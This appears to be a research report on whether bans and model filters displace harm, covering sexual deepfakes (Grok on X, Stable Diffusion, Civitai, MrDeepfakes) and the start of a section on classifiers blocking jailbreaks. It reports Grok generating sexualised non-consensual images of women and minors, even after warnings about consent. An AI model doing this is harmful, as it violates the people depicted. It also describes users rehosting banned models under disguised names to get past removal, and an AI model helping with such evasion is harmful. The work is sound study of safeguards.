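The Clean Shipping Alliance, a coalition of shipping companies that support scrubbers, argues that governments are banning discharge without showing that it does harm. Ship & Bunker's *Clean Shipping Alliance Questions Basis for Greenland Scrubber Discharge Ban* (2026) quotes the alliance's director, Andreas Chrysostomou, asking which risks Greenland had identified and how it had assessed them. He said that precaution "cannot replace the assessment that the IMO framework calls for". The Spanish shipowners' association, ANAVE, has also questioned whether Spain assessed the risks enough to justify going beyond OSPAR (Schuler, *Spain to Ban Ship Scrubber Wastewater Discharges Starting July 2027*, 2026).

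Local assessments would be useful, particularly for a ban covering a large area of open coast. But the IMO's guidelines also recommend restrictions or a ban where discharge conflicts with marine protection treaties, even without proof of local harm, and they cite Article 195 as an example. A government doing an assessment would also have to choose its own emission factors, because the IMO has not agreed on any.

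The alliance's own evidence includes Clean Shipping International's *EGCS at PPR 13*, which describes more than 1,000 washwater samples from around 80 ships, far more ships than most studies have sampled. The washwater added pollutants at levels well below major water quality limits. The paper argues that decades of scrubber use have produced no verified evidence of harm to the marine environment. But the results are little help in judging the effects of mixtures and unmeasured substances, which may explain the harm seen in laboratory tests.

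Chrysostomou also wants governments to compare whole fuel pathways, including the pollution from producing low-sulfur fuel. This comparison is reasonable, and the life-cycle studies attempt it, but their results for the open sea do not justify discharging washwater in harbours.

ANAVE also points out that owners invested heavily in scrubbers under international rules, and says that changing those rules undermines certainty. This argument is weaker for the many older scrubbers that have already paid for themselves, and Spain's ban still lets owners use their scrubbers outside the restricted areas. The argument is stronger for recent buyers and for ships that spend much of their time in port or close to shore. It is strongest for owners who paid extra for closed-loop systems to reduce their discharge and now face a ban on the small amount they still release.

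Those owners also need somewhere to unload the water. ANAVE doubts that Spanish ports have enough reception facilities, and DNV warns that many ships have limited tank space. Spain answers that ships can switch to low-sulfur fuel, which needs no reception facilities but costs more. If a ship stays in closed-loop mode and the port cannot take its water, emptying the tank just outside the boundary may be the cheapest legal choice.

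## Sexual deepfakes: filtered image generators and open alternatives

Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake images or videos that show real people naked or in sexual poses or acts, usually without their consent. Most of them depict women and girls. Most hosted image generators block requests for sexual deepfakes, but users can run open-weight generators without a filter. Did the filters reduce the number of deepfakes, or did people switch to open models instead?

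### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

In April 2022 OpenAI released DALL-E 2, which could turn a short description into a nearly photographic image. DALL-E 2 was a hosted model with several safeguards. OpenAI removed sexual images from the training data, blocked prompts that asked for explicit content or named celebrities, checked the finished images and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual images out of it anyway. But Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, found no evidence that anyone had used DALL-E 2 to make sexual deepfakes of particular people on a large scale. (They have since revised the paper, and the figures here come from the 2026 version.)

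Four months later, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion with open weights. It came with a licence and a filter for sexual images, but users who downloaded the model could switch the filter off. The model's training data, taken from the web, included pornography and some child sexual abuse material. Other developers soon released tools for adding a particular person's likeness, and then "nudify" apps and websites, which make the person in an uploaded photo appear nude. In September 2023 the research company Graphika counted more than 24 million visitors to 34 such services.

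Most of this was probably not displacement, because Stability AI would presumably have released its model whatever OpenAI did. An unknown number of the people who made deepfakes with Stable Diffusion would have used DALL-E 2 if its filter had allowed it, and the filter only delayed them by about four months.

### When Stability AI filtered its training data

In November 2022 Stability AI removed adult images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, a safeguard that users could not simply switch off. Users complained, and one wrote on Reddit that people had abandoned the model because it could not make sexual content. The company appears to have resumed training on such images for its next major model, SDXL, released in July 2023.

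Kamachee and colleagues compared the three generations on Civitai, the most popular site for sharing models that people have adapted to make sexual content.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.x | Stable Diffusion 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search hits for sexual images | over 179,000 | 128 | over 300,000 |
| Adapted models tagged as sexual | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models per non-sexual model | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |

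They see a strong association between filtering the data and less sexual use, but say other changes to the models may have contributed. The last row suggests that the effect is smaller than it appears from the first two. It implies about 76,000 non-sexual versions of Stable Diffusion 1.x and only about 930 of 2.x. Sexual versions of 2.x were about 200 times rarer than those of 1.x, but non-sexual ones were also about 80 times rarer. So people mostly didn't use 2.x for anything, although the filtering may have been one reason.

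People who wanted sexual images could also keep using version 1.x, which was free and already in many of their hands. Stability AI's filter clearly worked on the model it was built into, but there is much less reason to think it reduced the total number of sexual images people generated.

### Which video models people use

Video generators have since followed the same pattern, with filtered hosted models alongside open ones. To find out which open models people use for sexual videos, Kamachee and colleagues studied the ten families of open-weight video models that had more than 10,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face, another model-sharing site, as of October 2025. They counted search results for each family on Civitai, on a site that archives Civitai's models, and in six Reddit discussion groups, three ordinary and three sexual.

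For each model they divided its share of the sexual results by its share of the ordinary ones. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 40.08% of the hits in the sexual Reddit groups and 15.79% in the ordinary ones, which gives a ratio of 2.54. A ratio above 1 means that a model is over-represented in sexual content. Four models exceeded 1 on at least one measure:

| | Hits on Reddit | Models on Civitai and the archive | Videos on Civitai |
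|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 2.54 | 1.50 | 1.04 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 1.90 | 0.89 | no data |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.70 | 0.67 | 1.48 |
| LTX-Video | 0.04 | 2.33 | 0.17 |

Kamachee and colleagues describe all four models as disproportionately used for sexual content. This is convincing only for Wan, which is above 1 on all three measures, while the other three models each exceed 1 on a single measure. Even Wan is barely over-represented among sexual videos on Civitai, where it accounts for 94% of the sexual videos and 91% of the ordinary ones.

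Alibaba says in one sentence of its technical report that it filtered inappropriate content out of Wan's training data. Either the filter was weak or users later trained the model to generate such content. Alibaba did not reply when the researchers asked for details.

Search counts are only a proxy for deepfakes because they include all sexual content, even content that shows no real person. The researchers didn't search for actual deepfakes because doing so would have raised ethical and legal problems. The counts also can't show that anyone switched from a hosted generator to an open model, since they cover one period and don't track individual users. Someone who downloaded Wan after giving up on a hosted generator looks the same in the data as someone who had never tried anything else.

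The researchers also counted mentions of Grok Imagine, a hosted generator whose developer, Elon Musk's company xAI, deliberately allows sexual content. In November 2025 it accounted for 12.7% of the sexual discussions in their Reddit sample, which suggests that some people choose a hosted tool when one is permissive enough.

### The case for friction

Kamachee and colleagues argue that filtering the next model is still worthwhile, even if Wan is already on thousands of computers. They reject the view that it would be pointless, which they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They point out that many of the people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, so even a modest obstacle should stop some of them. They compare this with online piracy, where removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, although determined users could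 still find pirated copies.

They also think early releases shape what comes later. A model without safeguards attracts a community that builds tools and guides around it, which makes creating sexual deepfakes seem normal. If most models have safeguards, lawmakers can more easily single out people who deliberately bypass them.

The general point fits the crime research, in which casual offenders often gave up when their usual opportunity disappeared. But piracy is an imperfect comparison because a frustrated pirate can buy the film, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute. Lack of skill is also less of an obstacle than it seems. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier audit of 20 nudify websites, which needed only a photo and a click, and reports prices as low as $0.06 an image. A teenager's main obstacle may therefore be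 finding and paying for such a site, which is much easier than running an open model.

### Grok's image edits on X

The failure of xAI's filters on its chatbot, Grok, was a large test of what filters on hosted models achieve. Grok has a public account on the social network X, which belongs to the same business. Users could reply to someone's photo and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. During December 2025, more and more users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis.

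AI Forensics, a European non-profit, collected about 20,000 of Grok's images from 25 December to 1 January. Its report, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found that 53% showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81% of those people appeared to be women. About 2% of all the images showed someone who seemed to be 18 or younger.

On 31 December, Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted over 4.4 million images on X in the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times investigation by Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026). They used AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualised images of women, or about 200,000 a day.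 A separate analysis of a single day, reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026), found about 6,700 an hour, or 160,000 a day.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, estimated a higher figure. It judged 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January to be sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the resulting estimate as 3.0 million sexualised images out of 4.6 million. The CCDH also counted images of men and children, covered two more days, and classed any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear as sexualised. Its estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

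Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that the CCDH didn't look at the original photos or the prompts, or try to establish consent. Some of the 3 million images may therefore show people who requested them themselves. Probably few do, because AI Forensics found that 95% of the posts mentioning Grok were replies to somebody else.

### What happened after each restriction

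On 8–9 January, X limited image generation by Grok's public account to paying subscribers. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), an update to its first report, found that verified users had made 22% of the images before this change and virtually all afterwards. According to Futurism, the website version of Grok remained free, so users could still generate images there without paying.

By 13–14 January, the share of Grok's images on X that showed people in minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10%. Around the same time, X announced that no user, paying or not, could use Grok's public account to put real people in revealing clothes. PBS reported that X would also block such images in places where the law prohibits them.

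Together these figures suggest a very large fall on X. If verified users went on making images at the same rate, the number showing people in minimal clothing fell to about 4% of its earlier level:

0.22 × (10% ÷ 53%) ≈ 0.04

Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. The craze took off with a joke on New Year's Eve, and crazes fade.

Tests after the restrictions gave very different results depending on where people used Grok:

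- On X, Conger and colleagues reported on 22 January that the public account now ignored most requests for bikinis. It still produced women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.
- On Grok's own website and app, the new restrictions did not apply. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and found that the great majority of the content showed nudity or sexual activity. It reported on 20 January that Grok could still produce sexualised images of people.
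- In tests of the chatbot by nine Reuters reporters, Grok produced sexualised images of them from clothed photos, often after a warning that the person had not agreed. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* gives the results as 45 of 55 requests on 14–16 January and 29 of 43 on 27–28 January. The drop from 82% to 67% could be chance in samples this small.
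- In June, WIRED reviewed hundreds of public links to material made with Grok Imagine. Dozens led to sexualised images or videos, including some made without the subject's consent, according to Social Media Today. xAI then removed the links that WIRED had found, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

The Reuters reporters also sent the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. All three refused every time.

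### Did the deepfakes move?

Public output on X fell, but it is unknown whether total output fell by as much, because nobody has published before-and-after counts for Grok's website and app, nudify sites or open models. The tests show what Grok could still do but not how many people used it. Outside researchers also have trouble getting data from X itself. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch into AI-generated sexual images on the platform, a problem that Marsh says goes well beyond Grok.

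The explicit material on Grok's website is weak evidence of displacement. xAI had offered a "Spicy Mode" for adult content there since August 2025, and on 7 January, before the first restriction on X, WIRED and AI Forensics reported very graphic images on the site. The restrictions may never have affected much of this harm. Some users surely moved from X to the website because it was free and made more explicit images, but there is no figure for how many.

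Even with a count, the displacement ratio would be hard to work out. On X, the fake picture appeared under the woman's own post, where she and her followers could see it. A privately made image may be more explicit but reach far fewer people, unless its maker shares it.

The start of the episode is more informative than the end. Open models and nudify sites were already available in December 2025, but they had not satisfied the people who then used Grok. When Grok, a popular hosted tool, offered the same thing free and in public, its image output rose fourteenfold in nine days. Some of those users may have come from nudify sites, but probably not most of them. If Grok had refused as its rivals do, they would often not have made the image at all. This is good evidence that filters on hosted models prevent a lot of casual abuse.

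It is weaker evidence about determined users. Many of the pictures on X were of people in swimwear, and joining in publicly was part of the appeal. Someone who wants explicit images of one particular person may be more willing to look elsewhere.

### What people use on 4chan

Some of those more determined users gather on 4chan, an anonymous forum with little moderation. Cui and colleagues collected 3,661 discussion threads from its Adult Requests board, covering 27 January to 8 March 2026, and identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes. People they classed as non-celebrities appeared in 56% of the deepfakes. The researchers used a commercial detection tool to estimate which model had produced each one.

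Most of the images and videos came from open models. The Stable Diffusion family accounted for 42.4% of the images and Flux for 15.3%, while Wan accounted for 66.5% of the videos. The researchers saw only a few cases of people getting such content from general-purpose hosted tools with content restrictions.

One would expect this whether filters pushed people to open models or these users had preferred open models all along. The study can't show which explanation is right, because it began nearly two weeks after the last of X's January restrictions and has no earlier period for comparison. The model shares also exclude photos in which only the clothing was altered, because the tool often mistakes these for real photographs. They don't show who ran the model either, since nudify sites often use open models too.

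The 4chan board had far too few deepfakes to replace the images that disappeared from X. It had 24,105, or about 590 a day, which is 0.3% of the 200,000 sexualised images of women that Grok had been posting daily. The 4chan images were generally much more explicit, so these figures compare only quantity.

Using open models indirectly was not easy, either. Most people on the board who wanted a deepfake asked somebody else to make it. Cui and colleagues counted 16,876 requests and found a matching reply to 22.6% of them. The true rate is probably higher, because their automatic face matching will have missed some replies. Still, a blocked user who turned to the board had a good chance of getting nothing. This route therefore has a low relative success in the displacement formula, but that does not apply to a user who pays a nudify site instead.

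Just 61 named users posted about a fifth of all the deepfakes, and 17 of them also gave others technical advice. The models they rely on are hard to remove. Nearly all the sexual models linked from the board were on one archive site, and 63% of the models shared there had been deleted from their original host at least once.

### Laws against the tools

Many laws on sexual deepfakes, such as the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, target the images, but a few target the tools used to make them. Kamachee and colleagues cite Arkansas's Act 827, from April 2025, which lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used for deepfakes if it lacked "reasonable safeguards".

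The European Union has gone further by amending its AI Act. The amendment took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It bans selling, supplying or using AI systems that make realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that make child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

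The ban also covers general-purpose generators, which companies may offer in the EU only with adequate technical safeguards, such as abuse-detection tools (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The EU's Digital Services Act applied to X as a very large platform, but in January AI Forensics noted that it didn't cover Grok's own website and app. xAI could therefore reduce its legal risk on X while leaving the same ability available there. The ban could close this gap, which the Grok episode exposed, because it applies to the AI system wherever the company offers it in the EU.

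Enforcement has lagged behind the rules. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed a new ban or just had to enforce its existing rules. The Commission announced an investigation of X over Grok in January but had not reached a decision by early December. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still accessible in the EU.

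One day is too soon to judge the ban. It can't remove open models that people have already downloaded, but regulators can go after the operators, customers and payment systems of nudify sites. These sites are also the easiest alternative for someone with no technical skill. If the EU shuts many of them out, filters on hosted models should also prevent more harm, because fewer of the people those filters block will have a convenient alternative.

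## Sexual deepfakes: a closed forum and a ban on a model-sharing site

People who make sexual deepfakes need an image generator and somewhere to post the results, and many also rely on ready-made models of particular people. In May 2025, two sites central to this activity stopped supporting it. The forum MrDeepfakes closed early in the month, days after the US Congress passed a law against such images, and the model-sharing site Civitai banned models of real people later that month. Activity on other sites grew after both changes, but there is much better evidence that it moved there from Civitai than from MrDeepfakes.

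### The TAKE IT DOWN Act and the end of MrDeepfakes

MrDeepfakes itself started because of a ban. In February 2018, Reddit closed r/deepfakes, a group with over 90,000 subscribers whose members put celebrities' faces on the bodies of porn performers. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) reports that many members moved to MrDeepfakes, which grew into a library of deepfakes and a source of technical help for making them.

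The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, whether the images are real or fake. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 28 April 2025, and President Trump signed it on 19 May. The criminal ban took effect immediately, but platforms had a year before they had to comply with the removal rules, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

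On 5 May, a week after the House vote, MrDeepfakes announced that it was shutting down because a "critical service provider" had withdrawn for good. Nobody has confirmed that the provider was reacting to the new law.

### How researchers estimated the effect on other sites

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, examined 4chan and two large pornography sites, all of which stayed open. They call the pornography sites Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them. They collected posts from November 2024 to September 2025 and treated the vote and the closure as a single event because the two came only a week apart.

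Activity on these sites changes for many reasons, so a before-and-after comparison would be misleading. The researchers used the synthetic control method, which estimates what would have happened without the event. For each site, the method takes sections devoted to other kinds of pornography, which the event should not have affected, and finds the weighted average of their activity that follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. The same weights then give the estimate for the weeks afterwards.

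Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the best match for the deepfake section before the vote was 60% of section X plus 40% of section Y. In one week after the vote, X has 1,000 posts and Y has 500:

expected deepfake posts = 0.6 × 1,000 + 0.4 × 500 = 800

If the deepfake section actually has 1,500 posts that week, the gap is 700.

To check whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the event had happened there. They then ranked the sections by how much worse the match became after the event. If the deepfake section comes first out of 27, the p-value is 1 in 27, or 0.037, which is the lowest that 27 sections can produce.

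### Where activity rose

The table gives the average weekly gap over the 23 weeks after the vote. A "new contributor" is someone who had not posted in the previous two months.

| Section | Measure | Weekly gap | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes and other fakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
| Website A, deepfakes and other fakes | New contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 | 0.037 |
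| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 | 0.020 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | New contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 | 0.018 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 | 0.535 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, "Adult Requests" | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 | 0.100 |

The result is clearest on Website A. Nearly everything in its section is a sexual deepfake, and the section has rules about who may appear in them. The gap adds up to about 17,000 extra posts in 23 weeks, a large number for a section that had 75,297 posts over the 48-week study.

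The data from Website B is harder to interpret. Its "AI-generated" tag covers anything made with AI tools, which could include pictures of people who don't exist. The tag for images altered to look like somebody else is "Fakes", and posts with that tag rose no more than chance would explain. Posts tagged "Celebrities" fell below the estimate, although that too could be chance. The researchers acknowledge that users may simply have changed their labels. Someone nervous about the new law might well tag a picture "AI-generated" instead of "Celebrities".

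The 4chan figure is so large partly because it includes every reply. Threads on the board averaged about 12 posts, so 3,294 extra posts would make roughly 280 extra threads. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86.1% asked for a sexual deepfake, which suggests about 240 extra requests a week, still a serious increase. Most requests seemed to concern private individuals, whom posters often described as girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

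### Did the activity come from MrDeepfakes?

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity between platforms. But they did not follow individual users from one site to another, so they could not easily distinguish growth in new demand from people arriving from MrDeepfakes.

The numbers suggest that arrivals from MrDeepfakes can't explain most of it. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, which was open for about seven years:

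48,734 posts ÷ 364 weeks ≈ 134 posts a week

Website A alone gained 737 posts a week, about 5.5 for every post lost when MrDeepfakes closed. It also gained 111 new contributors a week, or about 2,550 in total, while only 1,880 people had ever posted images or videos on MrDeepfakes. These comparisons are rough, because MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average near the end, some of its silent visitors may have started posting elsewhere, and a contributor who takes a two-month break counts as new twice. Even so, it seems more likely that much of Website A's growth would have happened anyway than that all of it was displacement.

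Activity on Website A also began to exceed the estimate before MrDeepfakes closed or the House voted. The gap opened in mid-March and was plain by mid-April. Users may have anticipated the law. They may also have been reacting to Britain's Online Safety Act, which required sites to assess their risks from illegal content by 16 March. The researchers reran the analysis with that date as the start and found a similar gap of 763 posts a week. This confirms that the growth was real, but the earlier start makes the closure of MrDeepfakes a less likely cause.

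An outage complicates the 4chan result. The site was offline from 14 to 25 April, ending three days before the vote, so the "after" period starts while users were still returning. Both the requests board and its estimate took until about 19 May to return to their earlier trend. People who had been waiting to post requests could have made the first weeks unusually busy, although that would hardly explain a gap that lasted for months. The study marks the p-value of 0.10 as significant because it is the lowest possible with ten sections, but it would fail the usual 0.05 threshold.

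A more general problem with all three sites is that the comparison sections mostly contain ordinary pornography, so the mix can't account for changes that affect only AI content. If image generators improve, deepfake posts will exceed the estimate even if the law Congress passed has no effect. Something similar had happened the year before. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that uploads of AI models of celebrities to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month the open image generator Flux came out.

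News coverage of the law and the closure may also have attracted people. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that activity on technical forums spiked after the media covered DeepNude, an app for undressing people in photos. Growth from publicity would be a harmful side effect of the law, but not displacement, because those people would not have moved from another site.

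Even if every extra post had come from MrDeepfakes, it would still be unclear whether total harm rose or fell. The study counts posts and contributors on three sites, but not views. It also doesn't measure what disappeared when MrDeepfakes closed, including its library and its technical help for beginners, so the displacement ratio has no usable denominator.

The study is more convincing on the narrower point that the law did not visibly deter people on these sites. None of the seven measures fell by a statistically significant amount.

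### A law that platforms did not yet have to obey

The removal duties did not apply until May 2026, nearly eight months after the study's data ended, and the researchers saw no evidence that any of the three sites was taking deepfakes down. They were therefore studying how users reacted to a new criminal ban and the prospect of removals, not to actual removals.

Removals may not achieve much on some of these sites. Website A offers no way to request a removal, and its registration and hosting records point to Belize. Posts on 4chan disappear within days, often before a removal request could take effect, and by then the person who asked for the image has it. Website B seems more cooperative. It keeps a list of over 700 sites, models and publishers whose material it has agreed not to host.

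Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro compare their results with what happened after Congress passed two laws against sex trafficking in 2018. Two large sex-advertising sites closed within two weeks. Another research team found that the closures had no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women, and that within months advertisements and visits had increased on offshore sites beyond the reach of US law.

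### Enforcement since May 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal duties on 19 May 2026. The FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints about platforms that ignore valid requests or provide no way to make them. It had already written to 15 large companies, including Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline.

The FTC also sent warnings to 12 companies that run "nudify" tools. It told them that they appeared to be breaking the law because victims had no way to request removals, and that penalties could reach $53,088 per violation. The letters were not a formal finding that any company had broken the law. Their complaint was also rather narrow, since a company could resolve it by adding a removal form while continuing to sell the same tool. Medeiros and colleagues argue that current laws overlook such tools and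 the people who distribute them.

In late September, the FTC was still urging victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour deadline, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026).

Prosecutors have taken the most forceful action so far, using the criminal part of the law. In June 2026 US authorities seized the web addresses of CFake and SOCFake, which published fake sexual images of famous women, and French police arrested a man in Nice. The seizure was the first of its kind under the Act, according to *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey). French investigators counted about 300,000 images and 7,000 videos of 14,000 people, along with 200,000 user accounts and 4 million views a month, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that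 published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

It is not known where CFake's users went. Its closure would be a better test than the closure of MrDeepfakes, because CFake was a large site and no major law passed in the same week. But the platform duties had taken effect only three weeks earlier, so their effects would be hard to separate fully from those of the closure.

### Civitai's ban on models of real people

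Most of the models that Civitai banned were small add-on files called LoRAs (low-rank adaptations). A LoRA adjusts a general image generator so that it reliably produces a particular person, style or object. According to Hawkins and colleagues, making a LoRA of a person takes as few as 20 photos, about 15 minutes and a computer with a powerful graphics card. Anyone who downloads the file can generate unlimited images of that person.

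Civitai had long banned sexual images of real people from its own pages but still allowed AI models that reproduced their likenesses. This left a loophole, because the site couldn't control what users generated at home. In May 2025 it banned those models too. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* attributed the change to pressure from payment companies and new laws in the US and Europe, and predicted that it would make nonconsensual AI pornography harder to produce, "at least temporarily".

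Users had begun organising an archive on the chat service Discord before the announcement, when Civitai first hinted at changes. They downloaded the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a much larger site for AI models of every kind. Some used a program that copied the files in batches. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that over 5,000 of the banned models were there by July.

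This is much clearer evidence of displacement than the forum study provides. The reporter took a list of models that Civitai had deleted and used the archive's index to find copies of them on Hugging Face. The people who made the copies were openly responding to the ban.

### How much of Civitai's collection moved

Several counts of Civitai's models of real people exist, and they measure slightly different things.

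| Source | Date | What it counted | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | December 2024 | Civitai models that their creators tagged "Celebrity" | 34,439 |
| Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* | January 2025 | Civitai add-ons with a "person of interest" flag | 33,804 |
| Wagner and Cetinic's list, reported by 404 Media | After the May 2025 ban | Models of real people that Civitai deleted | at least 50,000 |
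| 404 Media | July 2025 | Deleted models found on Hugging Face | over 5,000 |

The first two counts agree well even though they use different labels. The third is probably higher mainly because it is later. Users uploaded almost 2,400 celebrity models in December 2024, and at that rate they would have added about 12,000 more by the end of May.

The models found on Hugging Face equal about 15% of the earlier counts, or 10% of the models that Civitai deleted. The 10% figure is better because it compares the copies with the list they came from. It is also a minimum, since hundreds of people in the Discord channel were still finding and uploading models when 404 Media published its report.

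The share of harm that moved could be very different from 10%, because some models were far more popular than others. The 100 most popular celebrity models on Civitai, 0.3% of the total, had about 1.4 million of the 14.9 million downloads. If the archivists saved the popular ones first, a tenth of the files could account for much more than a tenth of the use.

However, the copies were harder to find. Uploaders gave them names such as "LORA" or "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. A user first had to know about the archivists' separate website, which lists what each file does and links to the copy. That is a small obstacle for a regular on a deepfake forum, but a bigger one for someone who might have come across the model while browsing Civitai. The crime-prevention studies suggest that casual users are the most likely to give up.

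The disguised names also make it hard to measure the increase on Hugging Face. Hawkins and colleagues found only 197 models of real people there in December 2024, but they searched by model name and left out files with few downloads. The same search would have missed most of the re-uploaded models.

The ban could not remove the copies that people had already downloaded, so it did not reduce the harm from them. Many of Civitai's models, with almost 15 million downloads by the end of 2024, were on private computers, where they worked as well as before.

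The ban probably had more effect on the supply of new models. Civitai had a leaderboard for creators of celebrity models and let users tip them in its own currency, although the tips totaled only about $1,500. Of the 2,804 people who had uploaded such a model, almost half had uploaded just one, while one user had uploaded 975. Those who had uploaded only one seem unlikely to have followed an archiving project to another site.

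Medeiros and colleagues give some idea of what replaced Civitai after the ban. They analysed 282,154 comments posted between June and November 2025 in a 4chan community devoted to sexual deepfakes. Users there shared 156 LoRA files, about 28 a month, for making images of 141 female celebrities. Civitai had almost 2,400 a month before the ban. The real total after the ban must be higher, because this community was only one of many possible channels and users also shared files through temporary file-sharing services and private messaging groups. The researchers see Civitai's policy as evidence that hosting sites can act effectively.

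### What Hugging Face did

Hugging Face did not answer 404 Media's questions, and the models were still on the site more than a week after the report. The company's rules forbid sexual content made without the consent of the people it shows, but it is less clear whether they forbid a model that could produce such content. 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people, while Hawkins and colleagues thought all such models probably broke a separate rule against publishing content without the consent of the people represented.

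Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found dozens of models whose names made their sexual purpose plain, including one of an actress who looked like a teenager. Transformer sent Hugging Face the links. By 24 July the company had removed some of the models but left others up, and it had not banned the few users responsible for most of the uploads. Its head of communications said staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and asked people to report anything they found.

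Most of this material apparently moved to Hugging Face because of Civitai's ban. But the model of the young actress had been there for almost five months, so somebody uploaded it well before the ban.

Hugging Face could have reduced the displacement considerably with little effort. The re-uploaded files were exact copies, and Civitai had already given each one a digital fingerprint, a code calculated from the file's contents. A hosting site can compare these codes automatically, whatever the uploader names the file. Users could get around the check by slightly altering each file, but they would have to alter thousands of them and keep their index up to date.

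### When bans reduce harmful activity

Research on other online bans is mixed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) as finding less harmful activity after a ban. That study examined hate speech on Reddit after the site banned some of its groups in 2015. Other studies found that banned communities carried on elsewhere, often in less visible places.

These findings are compatible because they concern different places. A ban can improve Reddit while some of the people it removes cause trouble on another site. The Reddit result still matters for the displacement ratio because it suggests that people don't always recreate a banned group elsewhere on the same platform. But it can't supply the other half of the ratio, which depends on what people did after leaving Reddit.

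Each forced move weakens a hateful discussion group because its members need to find one another, but a model file works just as well for one person on a private computer. Bans on sites like Civitai may therefore do most to protect people whose likeness nobody has yet turned into a model.

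## Biological weapons: filters on hosted models and the open-weight alternative

Researchers can count sexual deepfakes, but biological attacks are very rare. There seems to be no public case of a would-be attacker switching to an open model after a hosted one refused. Researchers therefore have to estimate displacement from the separate terms of the ratio, starting with how well the filters work.

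### Classifiers on hosted models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most about its filters. It writes a "constitution", a set of rules on which content to allow and which to block, and then trains small AI models called classifiers on examples of both. The classifiers check conversations as they happen.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested the first version of their classifiers on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The classifiers cut the share of jailbreaks that worked from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

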